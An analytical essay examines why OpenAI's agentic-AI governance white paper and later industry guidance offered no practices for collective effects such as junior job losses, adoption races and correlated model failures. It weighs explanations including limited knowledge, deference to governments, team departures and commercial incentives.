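| Too little was known | Stated | Many open questions about the collective effects |
| The task belongs to governments and society | Stated | Serious help for the people who were to take it on |
| Later guidance was for product teams | Inferred | Silence on public policy, but advice on anything engineers control |
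| Responsibility moved to other teams or lapsed | Inferred | Progress on an effect wherever some team is in charge of it |
| Companies that sell agents don't want to slow adoption | Inferred | Silence on advice that would cost sales |

### A standard needs someone who can break it

In his April 2024 talk, Shavit explained that one can arrive at practices like the seven in the white paper by imagining that an agent goes wrong and asking what someone could reasonably have done to prevent it. Near the end, he said this method left out many systemic problems that "don't have to do with any one actor's actions". His example was many people using the same agent, so that one event makes every copy fail in the same way.

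This method cannot be applied when agents cause job losses by working well. Suppose 1,000 employers each buy a reliable agent and hire one fewer junior employee. No agent has failed, and each employer can say that its own decision made no difference. Blaming any one of them could be unfair. Shavit and colleagues warned of cases in which a party takes the blame for an outcome it could not reasonably have prevented.

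Courts have the same difficulty. Shavit described a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, and lost. Shavit expected the norms for agents to emerge partly from such cases. But unlike that passenger, a graduate who never gets an interview doesn't know which company caused the harm or how much money it cost.

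The accountability scheme explains less well why the other effects were given no practices. A firm that skips its tests in an adoption race has already failed to follow the practice of evaluating suitability. In the white paper's example of a correlated failure, the lender could have prepared for its whole loan-approval system to stop, and an investigator could check whether it had.

Shavit explained that an agent and its monitor may share weaknesses if they run on similar models. An audience member then suggested letting users tick a box to have another company's AI check an agent's answer. Shavit called this a really good idea, because more independent checkers would catch more errors. A deployer could offer the tick box, so there was a party that could act on this kind of correlated failure.

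### What nobody knew in 2023

Shavit and colleagues wrote that people could hardly have foreseen how society would adjust to electricity and computers, so readers should "expect the unexpected" from agents too. They thought correlated failures were especially hard to guard against because such failures depend on both the AI system and its constantly changing environment.

Most of the evidence on young workers' jobs and on errors that models share came later, and much of it is still in dispute. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues wrote that research into the systemic risks of interacting AI was only beginning. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that every decision-maker will reject the same person, while Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with shared training data suggest that it can. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*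 also considers how much control people have over decisions about them, and finds some reasons to prefer one algorithm for everyone and others to prefer a variety. Recommending in 2023 that employers avoid monoculture would have been premature if researchers still disagree about the harm.

Shavit and colleagues also gave no advice on training agents to follow users' goals, because methods were changing too fast. By contrast, Shavit said the seven practices should surprise nobody experienced in building AI systems. They were largely what sensible developers already did, and developers had no comparable habits for dealing with job losses or adoption races.

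Still, the team proposed agent identifiers despite not knowing who would issue them. It also listed 36 open questions in the part of the white paper on single agents. The part on indirect impacts has no such list. If ignorance was the main obstacle, we would expect the most questions there, such as how many staff a lender should keep in case of a total failure, or what would show that automation had helped attackers more than defenders.

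Lack of knowledge is a good reason not to set firm standards, but it doesn't explain why there was no list of questions. The paper may have given the subject less attention, with about two pages on indirect impacts and nine on the practices. Shavit also introduced the systemic problems in his talk as a "sneak preview".

### Leaving it to governments and outside researchers

Shavit and colleagues wrote that AI developers "cannot answer these questions alone, nor should they". The questions were about the seven practices, such as how to balance safety against privacy and cost. The team published those practices anyway, so the need for outside help can't be the whole reason it offered none for the collective effects.

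A better argument for giving no practices is that Shavit and colleagues thought the effects would require "active mitigation by society". OpenAI can't set unemployment benefits, and many people would object if it tried to decide how many job losses a country should accept. Shavit and colleagues also said they wanted to start a public discussion without pushing it too strongly in one direction.

OpenAI offered to pay for some of the work society would need to do on the indirect effects. Its grants ranged from $10,000 to $100,000, for projects of three to eight months, and applications were open for 37 days. Seven of the call's eight areas of interest matched the seven practices, and the eighth covered all the indirect effects.

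OpenAI particularly wanted solutions that could influence agent development within about 12 months. A researcher who started in February 2024 and took the full eight months would have finished in October. This schedule suits a project on better approval screens more than one on employment, because the employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs took years to open.

OpenAI didn't name the winners in its grant announcement, but one funded project was Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, three papers on how much risk an agent should take on a person's behalf. For example, an agent booking a trip might have to choose between a cheap ticket with a tight connection and a more expensive one with a long wait. The first paper compares agents that act as a stand-in for a particular user with agents that people buy as ready-made tools. The second covers developers' responsibility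 for agents that take reckless risks, and the third covers ways to teach an agent its user's attitude to risk.

Rethink Priorities describes alignment as a relationship between AI systems, users, developers and society, but the papers are mainly about users and developers, and none is about the four collective effects. Other winners may have studied those effects, so this one project is weak evidence about the program as a whole.

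OpenAI offered much more that winter for research on how people could steer and trust AI systems much smarter than themselves. *OpenAI research grants*, a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists grants of $100,000 to $2 million for this work. The smallest of these grants equaled the largest for work on agents. OpenAI later gave about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. OpenAI may have considered alignment more urgent, or it may have expected governments and universities to pay for research on social effects, and the amounts are consistent with either.

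More recent grants are better evidence that OpenAI sees job losses as a matter for public policy. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reports that 14 projects on the economic and social impact of AI will share $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The average cash grant is about $71,000, well within the range of the earlier grants. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two American think tanks with different politics, will study how AI disrupts the workforce. The Progressive Policy Institute will design a "person-based benefits system".

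These projects may produce good advice for governments, but an employer about to give an agent half of someone's job also needs advice. In 2024, a family doctor asked Shavit how users and startups would help decide who was responsible for what. Shavit said he was not leading that work, though he hoped others would and offered to help. This resembles the problem in his plane ticket story, where everyone could have acted and perhaps nobody felt responsible.

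### Advice for people who build products

The intended readers can explain the lack of practices only in the later guidance. The white paper was written for scholars and practitioners in the hope of a "society-wide discussion". Later guides mostly help a team build or buy an agent, and an engineer choosing tools for a refund agent can't do much about national retraining policy. Anthropic's fullest discussion of collective effects came in its answers to a US government agency, which also suggests that the audience matters.

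Researchers, too, could more easily use the parts of the white paper about single agents. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call for research proposals, lists the white paper as background reading on how to give agents secure identities. This is only one citation, but it shows how guidance on a specific practice can reach researchers who can use it.

The needs of product teams don't explain why the guidance offers no practices for correlated failures. Engineers routinely plan for outages, and a product team could test a standby model as part of that work without help from a government. The readers of OpenAI's guide for business leaders also include people who decide how many juniors to hire.

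### Teams that moved or broke up

OpenAI's policy research team did the work for the white paper. Shavit compared the team to a think tank within the company because it studied how society as a whole should handle increasingly capable AI. By the time of his talk, he had moved to the policy planning team in Global Affairs.

Miles Brundage, another lead author, left OpenAI in October 2024. His AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI. He announced that the company would split the team among other teams, with its economic researchers working under OpenAI's new chief economist. Rosie Campbell, who had led the grant program for research on agents, left soon afterward. Brundage wrote that some limits on what company researchers can publish were reasonable, but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. He did not say that these limits had affected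 OpenAI's guidance on agents.

Other parts of OpenAI dealt with some of the collective effects. The *Economic Research Exchange request for proposals* invites outside researchers to study the effects of AI on the labor market with data on how people use OpenAI's tools. The company's Preparedness Framework covers models that could help attackers. Shavit and colleagues had already mentioned in a footnote that OpenAI's Preparedness work would include tests for such capabilities, so this division of labor began before anyone left.

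No team at OpenAI has been as clearly responsible for adoption races and correlated failures as the economists have been for job losses. This fits the idea that an effect gets attention when some team is responsible for it. But measuring job losses doesn't produce advice for employers, and OpenAI's guide for managers could have drawn on the economists' work.

The departures also can't explain the original gap, because the team was still together when it published the white paper with no practices for these effects. They can't explain the similar gaps in guidance from Anthropic and Google either. At most, they help explain why nobody at OpenAI turned the 2023 pointers into something more definite, and even that is uncertain without knowing what the team would have worked on next.

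### Advice that could cost sales

A company that sells agents has little reason to publish advice that would slow their adoption. This is an inference from incentives, and the public record doesn't show that OpenAI or any other developer held back advice to protect its sales.

An answer Shavit gave about enforcement makes the inference more plausible. He thought the practices for single agents would spread partly because users have a worse experience without them. If an agent keeps making mistakes, its users tell their friends and the company loses money. He imagined a review site like Yelp for agents. He contrasted this with testing models for dangerous capabilities, which users don't demand and governments may have to impose. Most collective effects resemble dangerous capabilities in this respect, because the people who buy agents may not notice them. For example, a manager will notice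 if an agent books the wrong flight, but may never meet the graduate the company would have hired if it hadn't bought the agent.

Advice on correlated failures could also send customers to competitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many agents will run on a few similar models if current trends continue. It says this appears to be an important part of developers' corporate strategies and cites documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

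Suppose a bank pays one developer $1 million a year. To keep a standby model ready, it would have to move $100,000 of that to another developer. The first developer's model has a 1% chance each year of failing completely, which would cost the bank $20 million and the developer $4 million in lost business. If the standby halves both losses, it saves the bank an average of $100,000 a year but saves the first developer only $20,000. That developer would therefore lose an average of $80,000 a year if the bank took its advice to keep a standby. It would gain only if a complete failure cost it more than $20 million.

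Developers do work together when it helps all of them sell agents. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was founding the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft and three other companies. The foundation is meant to look after open infrastructure that works across different companies' agents. The white paper had called for industry-wide collaboration on indirect impacts, and the foundation could be a natural place to agree on joint failure drills or a format for reporting shared faults. But its aim is to make agents work together, which has more obvious commercial benefits.

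Several facts count against the commercial explanation. Shavit and colleagues recommended costly monitoring and warned about adoption races, neither of which helps sales in any obvious way. OpenAI later limited access to the cyber capabilities of its strongest models, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development.

Developers also pay for some research on groups of agents. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, leading developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, and it has over $10 million. One grant went to the University of Toronto to study how sanctions could regulate groups of agents.

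The incentive also explains some omissions better than others. The guide doesn't advise banks to train more staff for an outage, though this advice would not send any business to a competitor and could make a cautious bank more willing to buy agents. An oversight, or a narrow idea of what the guide was for, seems at least as likely to explain that omission as a commercial motive. The incentive is a more convincing explanation for the lack of advice to hire more juniors, wait before adopting an agent or buy a second developer's model. It may also have become stronger since 2023, as agents turned from a research subject into a major product.

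### The case for a narrow scope

In their 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more explicit about leaving out structural risks, and they gave two reasons. The category is very large, and each risk often needs its own approach. These risks are also harder for developers to address, because the solutions often require new norms or institutions.

The first reason fits the white paper reasonably well. A plan for a model outage has little in common with a plan for lost entry-level jobs, and Shavit and colleagues expected some strategies to be specific to one field or risk. The second reason fits badly because new norms were the white paper's subject. Shavit told his audience that getting things right at OpenAI would not be enough without norms across society. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, were writing about technical defenses against misuse and misalignment,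 so new norms were outside their scope.

Other organizations have objected to the focus on single systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls it "insufficient" to work only on the safety and alignment of individual models, because different companies' agents increasingly interact on shared infrastructure. Schmidt Sciences warns that safeguards for individual agents may not anticipate the risks of the whole system. It is especially interested in groups that act like a "collective agent", with goals or abilities that nobody could predict from the members. These objections apply directly to correlated failures but less to job losses, which can happen even if no two agents interact.

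The best argument for a narrow scope is that a short list of clear duties is easier to enforce. If the baseline required deployers to "consider the effects on society", almost any deployer could claim to have done so. Insurers and courts might also use the list to decide who was careless, so an untested item could lead them to penalize a careful company. Developers also have reason to be cautious about industry-wide promises to slow sales, because an agreement between competitors to sell less can break competition law.

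This is a good argument against vague duties, but a lender can test whether its standby model works, and an investigator can ask for the result. Shavit and colleagues also had a way to publish advice before it was ready to become a standard. They could have proposed the standby test as a provisional practice and listed what they didn't know about it, such as how often to run it and how different the standby model should be.
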